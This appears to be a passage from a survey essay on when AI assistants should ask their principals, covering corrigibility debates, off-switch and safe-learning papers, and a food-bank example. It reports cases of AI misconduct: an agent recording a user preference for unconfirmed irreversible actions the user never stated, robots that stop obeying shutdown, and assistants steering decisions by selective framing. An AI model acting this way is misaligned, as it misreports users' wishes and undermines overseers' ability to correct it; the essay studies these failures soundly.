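Measuring people's own options, instead of the agent's, comes closer to what a principal cares about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI that increases people's power to pursue whatever goals they might conceivably have, and distributes that power fairly. The AI doesn't need to know which goals they have, but it does need to offer enough options without overwhelming people, and to consider carefully whether to offer harmful ones. The director would see the credit line as harmful because of her promise, and the AI couldn't learn that by counting her options.

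An assistant could combine the signs and ask whenever any one appeared. It would miss fewer important decisions but ask about almost everything, and needless questions can make it less likely to ask later. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks a coding agent to delete a file the user added that morning. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which the user never said. Decision theorists can weigh the trouble a question causes against the expected gain from the answer, but that gain depends on how much the principal cares about the outcome.

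### What a good human helper knows

Shah also doubts that impact can be measured without values, so he accepted the first half of Armstrong's argument. He agreed that any realistic safe AI would contain some information about human values, but he thought this was a weak conclusion because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of it, possibly more than he did. He saw no reason to conclude that developers must build in *all* of human values. An AI could do what a well-motivated human would do when working for someone else, which requires some knowledge of values but not a view on every exotic case in moral philosophy.

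Armstrong asked what an AI should do if its actions would decide which of two designs for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) someone deployed, when either design would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah answered that it should do what a good personal assistant would do, and gave a series of fallbacks:

1. Tell the human about both possibilities, give them true and useful information about the consequences, and ask which they want.
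2. If the answer would depend on something like the order of the questions, ask how they would like to be asked.
3. If that doesn't settle it either, pick at random or take an average.
4. If there is no time to ask, guess which option they would prefer and take it. Shah assumes that this won't happen often.

Wei Dai offered several harder cases, including an AI that has to respond to a threat to create vast numbers of suffering simulated people. Shah replied that his claim covered only failures caused by an AI not knowing what a person values. In one of his examples, an AI injects its user with heroin because it predicts that the user will then want more. In the other, an AI doesn't know whether its user would rather explore space or stay on Earth, guesses Earth, and takes irreversible steps that force the user to stay. Shah expects such failures to be unlikely, unimportant or avoidable by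 asking the person. The second example supports him well, since the AI can know that the choice is very important without knowing which option the user prefers.

Dai answered that threats do involve ignorance of values, because people who are unsure what they care about are easier to threaten. Someone who knew exactly how much simulated suffering mattered could decide more safely whether to give in to a threat to create it. Shah accepted this as an advantage of fully knowing human values. But the advantage is in deciding how to respond, and an assistant that received such a threat could know that its principal would want to hear about it without knowing how anyone should respond.

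In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes imagined an AI that would make him a cup of tea but let its supervisor decide whenever no option was clearly acceptable. Armstrong answered that to make the tea safely, the AI must know which trade-offs are acceptable, and that an AI that knows this already has so many human preferences that very little remains to be added.

Byrnes replied by comparing two instructions that an employer, Alice, might give a personal assistant. In the first, she asks for as much help as possible, but tells the assistant to be very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. In the second, she asks the assistant to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximise it in every possible situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought the first was basically doable and the second very hard. An assistant following the first could wait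 until it had several independent reasons to think an action acceptable. For example, it might have seen Alice do something similar, seen her watch happily while someone else did it, and asked her about it directly.

Armstrong called this very useful. He replied that the key point was whether an AI could have a genuinely low impact and keep the world away from situations in which people's preferences are ambiguous, and he offered the case of the two AI designs as a test. Another commenter suggested that it might be easier to recognise that an effect is morally neutral than that it is an improvement. Armstrong answered that an action with good and bad effects is neutral only if they balance, so the AI has to weigh both. This objection applies more strongly to an AI that must act alone than to one that can ask. An assistant that finds serious considerations on both sides has a reason to consult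 without knowing how they balance, though it still has to know which considerations are serious.

### Six centimetres to the right

In a follow-up written after further discussions with Gorman, Armstrong considered when a robot should ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it is vitally important if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The movement is the same in both cases, so a rule about movements can't distinguish them.

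But the example requires very little knowledge of values. The robot has to notice the cat, predict that it will crush the cat, and know that people don't want cats crushed. Almost anyone could say that last part about almost anyone else. The table's example of biscuits with nuts is similar. The assistant only needs to read the label and know that people don't want children to have allergic reactions. These cases count against signs that mention no values at all, but not against Shah's helper.

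Armstrong wants the robot to do more than know when to ask. It should ask in a way that brings out people's real preferences, notice when those preferences are ambiguous, and phrase further questions so that the answers approximate what people would say at their best. He argues that all of this is much easier for an AI that already knows people's extrapolated preferences (their values extended to situations unlike any they have judged), and may be impossible for one that doesn't. Most of these demands concern how to ask, which may well be harder than knowing when to ask, because the wording of a question can change the answer. An assistant could fail to meet them and still write to the director about the right decisions.

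Armstrong also thinks that Shah's argument depends heavily on the phrase "well-motivated". A hostile AI required to seek feedback would look for ways around the rule. An AI that cared only about following the rule might fill the universe with imitation humans who constantly gave it feedback. Shah's fallbacks are safe only for an AI that already wants to use them as intended, and Armstrong suspects that giving an AI this desire requires far more of human values than people assume.

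Byrnes separates learning what people value from making an AI care about it. He suggests that an AI could form a decent concept of actions most people would find uncontroversial by watching enough YouTube videos. More complicated norms would require more videos, but developers would have no more work to do to point the AI's motivation at the finished concept. One person's exact preferences, including quirks and edge cases, would take much more. On this view, Armstrong could be right that the AI needs to know a great deal, but wrong that building it is nearly as hard as giving it one person's complete values.

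Armstrong objected that an AI can do something that looks ordinary in a way that isn't. For example, it might make an explanatory video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, and choose a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that viewer. Byrnes answered that training an AI to earn good grades from people would probably produce this behaviour, but that he had a different design in mind. A test based on familiarity still faces the difficulty whatever the AI's motives, because someone has to decide which details of an action count when comparing it with earlier ones.

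### Helping an alien

Shah thought that a human, Alice, could meet Armstrong's demands when helping another human, Bob, without knowing Bob's extrapolated preferences. He thought she could even help an alien. He expected her to make mistakes, but probably not disastrous ones unless the alien's values were very strange, such as a belief that the worst possible universe is one in which anybody ever says a certain word.

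Armstrong doubted that Alice could help an alien whose mind was different enough from a human's. She would first need a theory of mind for it, a way to infer what it thinks and wants from what it says and does. Without one, she would read human motives into its behaviour. Shah agreed that she would need one, and said that she should learn it first and be very conservative until she had.

Armstrong reversed the roles in *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* to show how this could go wrong. An alien studying humans decides that people are sincere when they speak emotionally in public and insincere when they speak calmly in private. Her own species behaves roughly this way, and she finds plenty of evidence that humans do too. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and obey them, so she concludes that the praise is sincere. When someone takes her aside and calmly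 explains her mistake, she politely agrees, because her theory implies that neither of them is being sincere. If people then stage an emotional correction in public, it sounds forced, so she adds a rule for ignoring forced displays.

The alien in this story could predict human behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what humans want. Armstrong argued that observation alone can't determine a person's preferences, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and irrationality. A learner has to start with some assumptions about how the two combine. Armstrong wasn't sure whether a few simple assumptions would be enough or the learner would need many subtle ones.

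One commenter was surprised that the alien was so confident, and would have expected a learner in her position to be too uncertain to act. Another thought that giving an AI some labelled examples of good and bad things would solve the problem, since the examples would also show it which kind of speech to trust. Both replies support Shah, as does the fact that language models learn from human writing, which makes them much less alien than Armstrong's student. But being conservative also requires assumptions. For example, Alice may use a forbidden word when she asks her alien whether any words are forbidden.

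### Following instructions as intended

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over AI that follows instructions. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), the researcher Seth Herd had argued that an AI whose central goal is to do what people tell it avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely. Herd also calls this approach "do what I mean and check". The AI works out what the person meant, predicts the results, and checks with them before it acts.

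Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (May 2025) lists weaknesses of the idea, and a commenter added another. The commenter argued that people want an AI to do what they mean rather than follow their words literally, and what they mean depends on what they value. An AI that understood those values perfectly and was properly motivated to act on them would therefore be functionally the same as an AI that had the values itself. It would even stop when told to, because anyone giving it an instruction would also implicitly want that.

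Another commenter agreed that the word "mean" reintroduces value learning, but denied that the two kinds of AI would be the same. A person's behaviour can support several conflicting accounts of what they value. Someone who keeps failing to quit smoking may really want to quit, or may really want to smoke and be trying to quit for other people's sake. An AI can't satisfy both accounts, and it might settle the conflict by doing as it is told or by acting on its own judgment. In the first commenter's milder example, an AI that was asked to fetch coffee and took as much initiative as possible might rearrange the person's life so that they slept better and no longer wanted coffee.

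Herd accepted that following instructions perfectly requires perfectly understanding the person's values. But he argued that following them imperfectly tolerates much more error than acting on imperfect values, because the person can explain as much as they like and the AI can ask as often as it needs to. That is a good reason to prefer an AI that checks, but it assumes the AI can tell when it needs to ask. Herd's post recommends that the AI predict the likely results of *major* requests before carrying them out, so the AI has to separate major requests from minor ones. For example, the assistant may order pens without asking if the director writes "use up the rest of the stationery budget", but it should ask what she means if she writes "use up the rest of the reserves".

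### Some, most or nearly all

By the end of the 2021 exchange, Armstrong wrote that everyone in it agreed that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it has enough assumptions about how people work to deduce the rest when required. He and Shah disagree about how much an AI must know before asking becomes reliable. Shah thinks that a habit of asking people can be one of those assumptions. Armstrong thinks it might not be, because people's answers help most when the AI is already close to understanding them.

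Armstrong has given different estimates of how much of our values an AI needs to know to have a low impact. In 2019 he wrote that finding a suitable definition of low impact was "strictly easier" than defining a complete set of good values. People who disagree about politics and religion can agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. When Krakovna suggested that an impact measure could use some information about preferences, as long as it needed less than general value learning does, he fully agreed. Two years later, he thought that very little of the work of defining our values would remain once an AI could safely make the cup of tea. By then he had in mind a much more powerful AI, one that could copy a strawberry cell by cell. A more powerful AI faces more trade-offs that nobody has considered before, so his later estimate may be right for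 that AI and far too high for one that buys groceries.

If a hundred directors with different values would all want to hear about a three-year contract, an assistant can classify the contract correctly without knowing which of them it works for. This argument from agreement shows only that the classification doesn't depend on the values they disagree about. It may still depend on much of what they share, and people share a lot, including a dislike of debt, hunger, humiliation and harm to animals.

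How much this matters depends on where the knowledge comes from. An assistant can learn the values people share from almost anyone, and language models have already learned many of them from text. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes using only a short list of values. Its agent puts deference first, then keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth and having a low impact, and considers its task only after these. The paper proves that such an agent rarely violates its safety conditions if it has learned each item accurately enough, which depends on the training data. Because the list includes low impact, the agent still has to learn which effects count.

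An assistant can't learn from other people how its own principal differs from them. For the food bank, those differences include the promise to the trustees never to borrow and the refrigerator company owner's seat on the board. The director could explain both in two sentences if she thought of them before the offers arrived.

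## What does the mathematics of asking for help show?

An assistant can work out whether a question is worth asking before it knows the answer. Decision theorists do this by comparing two ways of choosing. The assistant can pick the best action by its present knowledge, or it can learn some fact first and then pick. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning first:

value of information = E[max U] − max E[U]

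U is how good an action turns out to be for the principal, "max" means choosing the best available action, and E is the average over everything the assistant is unsure of. In E[max U], the assistant can choose a different action for each answer it might hear, while in max E[U] it must choose one action for all of them. E[max U] minus max E[U] can't be negative, because the assistant can always do what it would have done without the answer. The assistant should ask when this difference outweighs the burden of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when AI agents should seek clarification, traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

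### Whether to change bakers

Suppose the food bank's assistant finds a cheaper baker. If the director doesn't mind the change, switching is worth 10 units to her. If she would object, perhaps because the present baker is an old friend of the charity, switching is worth -200 units. The assistant puts the chance of an objection at 2%. Asking her takes time and patience worth 3 units, and staying with the present baker is worth 0.

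- Switching without asking is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8.
- Asking first is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 − 3 = 6.8, because the assistant stays with the old baker if she objects.

The assistant should therefore ask. The value of information is 9.8 − 5.8 = 4, which is more than the 3 lost by asking. All of that value comes from the one case in fifty where her answer would prevent a loss of 200.

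The assistant could be badly wrong about the 200 and still make the same decision:

| Estimated loss if she objects | Best expected value without asking | Value of information | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 (switch) | 0.4 | Switch without asking |
| 150 | 6.8 (switch) | 3.0 | Either |
| 200 | 5.8 (switch) | 4.0 | Ask |
| 1,000 | 0 (stay) | 9.8 | Ask |

Any estimate above 150 leads the assistant to ask. The probability can be rough too, because with a loss of 200, asking is best whenever the chance of an objection is between 1.5% and 70%. Above 70%, the assistant should stay with the old baker. It doesn't need to know why she might object, or how she would rank the two bakers against a new van.

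An estimate of 20 reverses the decision. If the true loss is 200, this mistake lowers the expected value by only 1, from 6.8 to 5.8. If the true loss is 20,000, switching without asking has an expected value of about −390. Large underestimates are therefore much more dangerous than large overestimates.

But an assistant can't be both safe and useful if it treats everything as a serious risk. If it assumed a 2% chance of losing 200 on every purchase, it would ask about all the large ones. It would not buy a box of pens worth 1, because even asking would cost more than the pens are worth. To avoid this, it has to know that directors rarely have strong feelings about pens.

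The cost of asking also depends on the principal. If the director minded interruptions slightly more, raising the cost of a question to 5, the assistant should switch without asking. The cost changes during the day too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research finding that the timing of an interruption affects how well human workers do their task.

Some AI agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. An assistant with a threshold of 95% would change bakers without asking, since it is 98% sure the director won't mind, and it would still not ask if an objection meant losing the shelter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise such thresholds because they need retuning for each task. Their language-model agents weigh the expected gain from an answer against the effort the question demands of the user, so the same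 rule can serve for a casual game and a medical diagnosis.

Researchers can compute the exact value of a question if they know everything about the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test in which an AI agent draws up a plan while a human operator holds some of the relevant facts. A program solves the planning problem and calculates how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stayed hidden. The test also includes facts that don't change the best plan, and a good agent doesn't ask about those. A real assistant has no such program and has to estimate a question's value from its own understanding of what might matter.

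### What the assistant never considered

If the assistant gives an objection a probability of zero, the value of asking about it is zero, however large the loss. If it had never considered that the company's owner might sit on the director's board, it would accept the refrigerators without writing to her. The rule works with a rough spread of possible values, but the spread must include the ones that matter.

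The same arithmetic explains why a robot might leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the human chooses sensibly, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good does better by waiting. With the baker's numbers, waiting is worth 9.8 and acting 5.8. A robot that is certain of the human's wishes gains nothing by waiting, which is a separate problem with robots that have learned all they can. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when humans sometimes choose badly, a robot will keep its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

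A robot's uncertainty about what people want doesn't help if it is considering the wrong set of possible goals. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which programmers made an error in that set. The robot was still trying to learn what people wanted, but the error removed its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on something smaller that people can check, such as a single verified module, instead of on a whole set of beliefs being right.

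*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant extras. The paper therefore recommends giving robots a more complex model when in doubt. It also describes a way for a robot to detect that something is missing. Under one standard method of estimating preferences, a robot with a complete model should nearly always agree with the person's first order, so if it would disobey that order, its model has probably left something out. This could help an assistant that receives a puzzling instruction, but the director gives no instruction about refrigerators she hasn't heard of.

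### Questions about side effects

An assistant can also choose its questions without estimating any probabilities. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot has a list of the features of its surroundings that it can change. The user doesn't mind changes to the *free* features, and the robot must never change the *locked* ones. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

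In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Two slower routes each involve moving a different box, which might hold something fragile, and then opening a door. The slowest route goes around both boxes and opens the same door. There is also a third box and another closed door. The robot works out its best route under each set of permissions it might receive. None of these routes involves moving the third box or opening the other door, so it never asks about them. It can also work out that the first two boxes matter only if it may open the door on the way to the switch.

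The robot does all this with no idea whether the user cares about carpets. It can work out what it needs to ask by calculating which side effects would help with its task. This is good evidence that an assistant can choose sensible questions while knowing very little about its principal's values.

The robot may be allowed to interrupt only once, with a question about a limited number of features. For each possible question, it finds the permissions under which a different question would have helped most, and measures the shortfall. It then asks the question with the smallest shortfall. Suppose the food bank could save £50 a week by taking deliveries at five in the morning, which would wake the shelter's residents, or £30 a week by storing pallets in the hallway. The assistant may ask about only one of these. If it asks about the deliveries, the worst case is that the director refuses them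 but would have allowed the pallets, a shortfall of £30. The shortfall could reach £50 if it asks about the pallets, so it asks about the deliveries.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a grid of 36 squares with ten carpets placed at random. The method always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

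But some knowledge of the director's values would improve the choice. She is very unlikely to let anyone wake the residents at five. If the chance of permission is 5% for the deliveries and 50% for the pallets, asking about the deliveries saves £2.50 a week on average and asking about the pallets saves £15. An assistant that lacks this knowledge wastes its question, but it doesn't wake anyone, because it changes nothing without permission. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that shortcuts in their calculations may lead the robot to ask a less useful question, but the robot's safety depends on how it chooses its final route.

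Sometimes every useful plan has a side effect that the user hasn't approved. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh looked for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

All of this depends on the list, because the robot can ask about the carpet only if the designers included it. According to *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), designers can't in practice identify every harmful side effect in advance, because people use the same agent in many different settings. The deployed agent often doesn't know about these effects either. A list for the food bank might include cost, noise and blocked hallways but leave out the embarrassment of refusing a trustee's gift through an assistant.

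### Learning without being wrong

Learning theorists study whether an assistant can start out ignorant, ask when it needs to, and eventually stop asking. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that may reply "I don't know" but must not give a wrong answer. After each "I don't know", it receives the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. The learner succeeds if it gives this reply fewer than a fixed number of times, whatever cases it meets and in whatever order.

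In one example, a bar has a customer who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight but doesn't know who either person is. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, so learning each group separately could take 1,024 questions. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evidence so far. If all of them lead to the same prediction for tonight's group, it makes that prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the answer it then receives rules out at least one pair. It therefore needs fewer than 90 questions.

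A second example is finding the cheapest route through a network. Each step has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights unknown to the learner. Suppose a step with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a step with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The learner can subtract the second from the first to deduce that a step with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2. It can't deduce the cost of (0, 0, 1), and it can detect this. A learner that guessed weights to fit its data could go on taking a more expensive route forever. If observations are free of noise, a learner that asks only when it can't deduce a cost never needs more questions than there are features.

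The learner in the bar can tell when to ask from the first night, before it knows anything about who starts the fights, so in this case knowing when to ask is easier than knowing the answer. But the learner stops asking only because it has learned the answers, and its early ignorance is harmless only if the owner can tolerate the questions.

An assistant that must never make a mistake sometimes has to ask far too many questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) describes a class of problems in which exactly one case differs from all the others. Suppose the director objects to one of 1,024 suppliers and the assistant has no idea which. If it must never choose the wrong one, it may have to ask about 1,023 of them. But if it is allowed one mistake, it doesn't need to ask any questions, because it can use any supplier until she objects.

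Sayedi and colleagues work out the general trade-off between mistakes and questions. With a million possible rules for what the director wants, an assistant that may never be wrong can need 999,999 questions. Allowing one mistake reduces this to about 1,400, two mistakes to 300, and five to 60. The assistant saves questions by giving the majority answer without asking when only a few of the remaining rules disagree with it. If that answer is wrong, the assistant can eliminate nearly all the remaining rules. This works well for learning which biscuits the director prefers, but not for learning which ones contain nuts, where a single mistake could do serious harm.

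The two kinds of theory are closely related. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) shows that, if the learner always finds out the right answer afterwards, a learner that must never be wrong is one for which the loss from a mistake is infinite and the loss from asking is finite. In the baker's arithmetic, an infinite loss would make it worth asking whenever there was any chance of an objection, as long as the purchase was worth more than the loss from asking.

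Li and colleagues assume that the true rule is among those the learner considers. If the fights instead start when two rivals meet, the remaining pairs may all agree on a wrong prediction, leaving the learner no reason to ask. Later evidence might rule out every pair and reveal the problem, but perhaps only after a fight. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the assumption in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* and found that learning could then be much slower, even for simple problems.

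### A pessimist with a mentor

Unlike these learners, which answer questions, an assistant takes actions, some of which have lasting effects. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent for this situation in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. At any step, it can let a *mentor*, who plays the part of the principal, choose the action instead.

The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and considers many possible models of how the world works. It gives each model a probability and updates these as it learns. It then decides as follows:

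1. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a level β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models.
3. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor would do better than the pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic plan is worth nothing, it lets the mentor decide.

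Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes a new kind of event on its own, though the mentor may cause one.

The proof uses a copy of the real world that is identical until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the copy from reality, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent takes seriously, and any plan that causes the event looks worthless. The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the probability the agent initially gave the copy. If *w* is 1 in 1,000, this bound guarantees nothing at a β of 95%, but it limits the chance of failure to 1% at a β of 99.999%.

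The designers don't have to describe the event, or even know that it would be bad. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes an assistant can be safe without knowing its principal's values. But like any rule based on novelty, this one treats harmless new events, such as a new pack size of printer paper, the same as harmful ones.

The models the agent considers must also include the true model of the world, the true model of the mentor and the relevant gloomy copies. Cohen and Hutter can meet these requirements by including an enormous range of models, but no computer could then carry out the calculation. Their results also don't establish how long the agent will take to become as good as the mentor, or to stop deferring.

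Some researchers prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches and intervenes. A charity's director might never think of taking out a complicated loan that would ruin the charity, but she might not recognise the danger if her assistant showed her the paperwork. So an assistant that asks "what would you do?" is safer in this respect than one that asks "may I do this?"

### When mistakes can't be undone

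In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoided those huge calculations over models of the world by making a different assumption. Their agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying these chances gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series. The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor while asking about a smaller and smaller share of its decisions as the series gets longer.

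The first result is that any agent that asks for help with a vanishing share of its decisions will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from the answer for any other section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. That leaves at least 9,000 sections where it can only guess. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of just 1 in 40,000, the agent will make about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000. If a director's wishes varied in this way from one price to the next, nobody could assist her safely without constantly asking her.

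The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. Theorists measure simplicity with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the patterns under consideration allow every possible combination of actions. Suppose the director approves any purchase up to some limit and refuses anything above it. No limit would make her refuse a £50 purchase and approve a £500 one, so the VC dimension of such rules is one. When the VC dimension is finite, and the situations aren't too concentrated in places chosen to trip the agent up, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions that the agent asks about approach zero as the series gets longer. The same result holds for situations chosen in any way if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite.

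The agent usually follows the pattern that best fits the mentor's past answers, and occasionally asks at random to keep learning, which limits how often it is wrong. It also asks when its situation is too different from every earlier one where the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. This limits how much harm it can do when it is wrong.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later. In their example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. The agent can't find out which is which on its own without risking Hell. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that agents can recover from any mistake, or by judging an agent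 in Hell only on how well it does there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and may have gone to Heaven. They proved that the agent's average shortfall per decision still falls to zero, as does the share of decisions it asks about.

Both papers measure the agent's success against the mentor's, so the agent may still cause a catastrophe if the mentor does. The 2024 paper advises against using such a system unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe.

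### What counts as similar?

The agent has to judge which situations are alike. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this *local generalization*:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here *x* is the present situation, *x*′ is an earlier one, and π is the action the mentor takes in each. μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the situations, and *L* is a constant. The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did before. The assumption is that this difference is small when the situations are close. If the director approved an order for 40 loaves, ordering 42 should be almost as safe.

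Some assumption of this sort is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that this requires asking constantly, even when the mentor's behaviour follows a simple pattern.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a doctor's AI comparing a 3 mm spot on an X-ray with one of 3.1 mm. The two usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as close, but a better measure would place them far apart. The agent only has to calculate how far the present situation is from the nearest one it has asked about, without knowing how the better measure works or what *L* is. Plaut and colleagues think this is easier than constructing the whole measure, though still far from trivial. Their proofs assume that the agent calculates the distance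 perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built such a detector.

Even so, the assumption connects distance with harm, and what counts as harm depends on the principal. Suppose two companies make the food bank identical offers of refrigerators, and one company's owner sits on the food bank's board. If the assistant compares offers only by price, size and logo, the distance between them is zero. But the director would want to handle the board member's offer herself, while she would let the assistant refuse the other. No value of *L* can make the formula true here. The robot has the same problem if it compares only movements, because moving six centimetres to the right is the same movement whether or not a cat is in the way.

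The assistant could include more features, such as who owns each company and whom they know. Adding a feature can only move situations further apart, so at a fixed threshold the assistant will ask at least as often as before. It doesn't have to know which features matter to the director, as long as its list includes them. This agrees with what *Should Robots be Obedient?* found about robots with extra features in their models.

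This requires many more questions. In the 2025 theorem, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of features. Ignoring the formula's other factors, the limit for an assistant that makes a million decisions is about 18% of them with three features, 53% with ten, and 93% with a hundred. These limits are for the worst case, and a real assistant might need far fewer questions. But they show how knowing the director's values helps, because an assistant that knows which ninety-seven of a hundred features she doesn't care about can ignore them and ask much less often.

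Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent some data at the start would also greatly reduce the number of questions it asks, because it would no longer have to learn everything from the mentor. An assistant built on a language model already has a lot of such data. In the refrigerator case, it would still have to look up the company's owner and check the name against the list of trustees, which takes a few seconds if the list is in its files.

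## Whose answer counts, and can the assistant ask without shaping it?

On many decisions, the food bank's director has no settled view, and her answer will depend on what the assistant shows her. The calculation of whether to ask leaves this out. It assumes that when the assistant uses 3 units of her patience to ask whether she minds a change of baker, it learns a view she already held. Suppose the assistant has rightly decided to ask her about replacing the van, and finds forty used vans for sale nearby. She won't read forty advertisements, so it sends her three. If it sends the three cheapest, she will buy a cheap van and feel that the choice was hers.

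### The billionaire's photographs

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is writing a will to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide, but he has no time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and then choose relevant pictures.

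The valet has no doubt about whose decision this is, but he may not be able to select photographs fairly without knowing something about the billionaire's values. Suppose he picks thirty at random from a collection of 3,000. If one grandnephew grew up abroad and appears in 1% of the pictures, there is about a 74% chance that the thirty will leave him out. The valet could instead bring the same number of pictures of each grandnephew, but that relies on an idea of fairness that the billionaire may not share.

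Armstrong makes the case harder in several ways. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If not, should the valet still include pictures that show who flattered the billionaire? Or suppose the billionaire would admit the truth only after a conversation that most people would call very manipulative.

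Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he denies how much his mind has declined and misremembers his younger self. The valet could serve him as he is now, as he used to be, or as he thinks he used to be. The same difficulty can arise within a single week if an employer has violent mood swings.

In the last variant, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could dwell on administrative costs, tell moving stories, or steer him towards health, animals or poor countries. All of these fit the billionaire's present ideas, but each would leave him with different values.

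Armstrong concludes that, outside a few simple cases, an AI can't be strongly corrigible without working out human values. He argues as follows:

1. An AI could plausibly learn to avoid tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information.
2. A very persuasive AI could lead people to the same conclusions by pleasanter means, such as a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. No list of forbidden methods would be complete.
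3. To judge whether the AI has manipulated someone, it is therefore necessary to compare what the person now believes and values with some ideal version of what they should have come to believe and value.
4. To make that comparison, the AI has to do almost all the work of establishing the person's true values. Once it has done that, it could simply pursue them, and deference would add little.

Armstrong concedes that the AI might only need to find a range of acceptable results. He also thinks weaker forms of corrigibility, such as making an AI indifferent to which conclusion a person reaches, can help people while they work out how to build something better. But he thinks such methods can at best turn the AI's influence into a random walk, so that it still influences people but doesn't steer them towards a target.

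Suppose the director would approve a new van 70% of the time if the assistant mentioned the repair bill first, and 45% of the time if it mentioned the purchase price first. The assistant could get the van approved more often by always starting with the repair bill. If it instead chose the order by coin toss, she would approve 57.5% of the time. The assistant would no longer be steering her, but the order would still determine her answer in at least a quarter of cases.

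### What is the valet trying to do?

Christiano and Rohin Shah rejected Armstrong's third step in comments on the post. They thought that corrigibility depends on what the AI is trying to do, and that nobody can infer this from the outcome alone.

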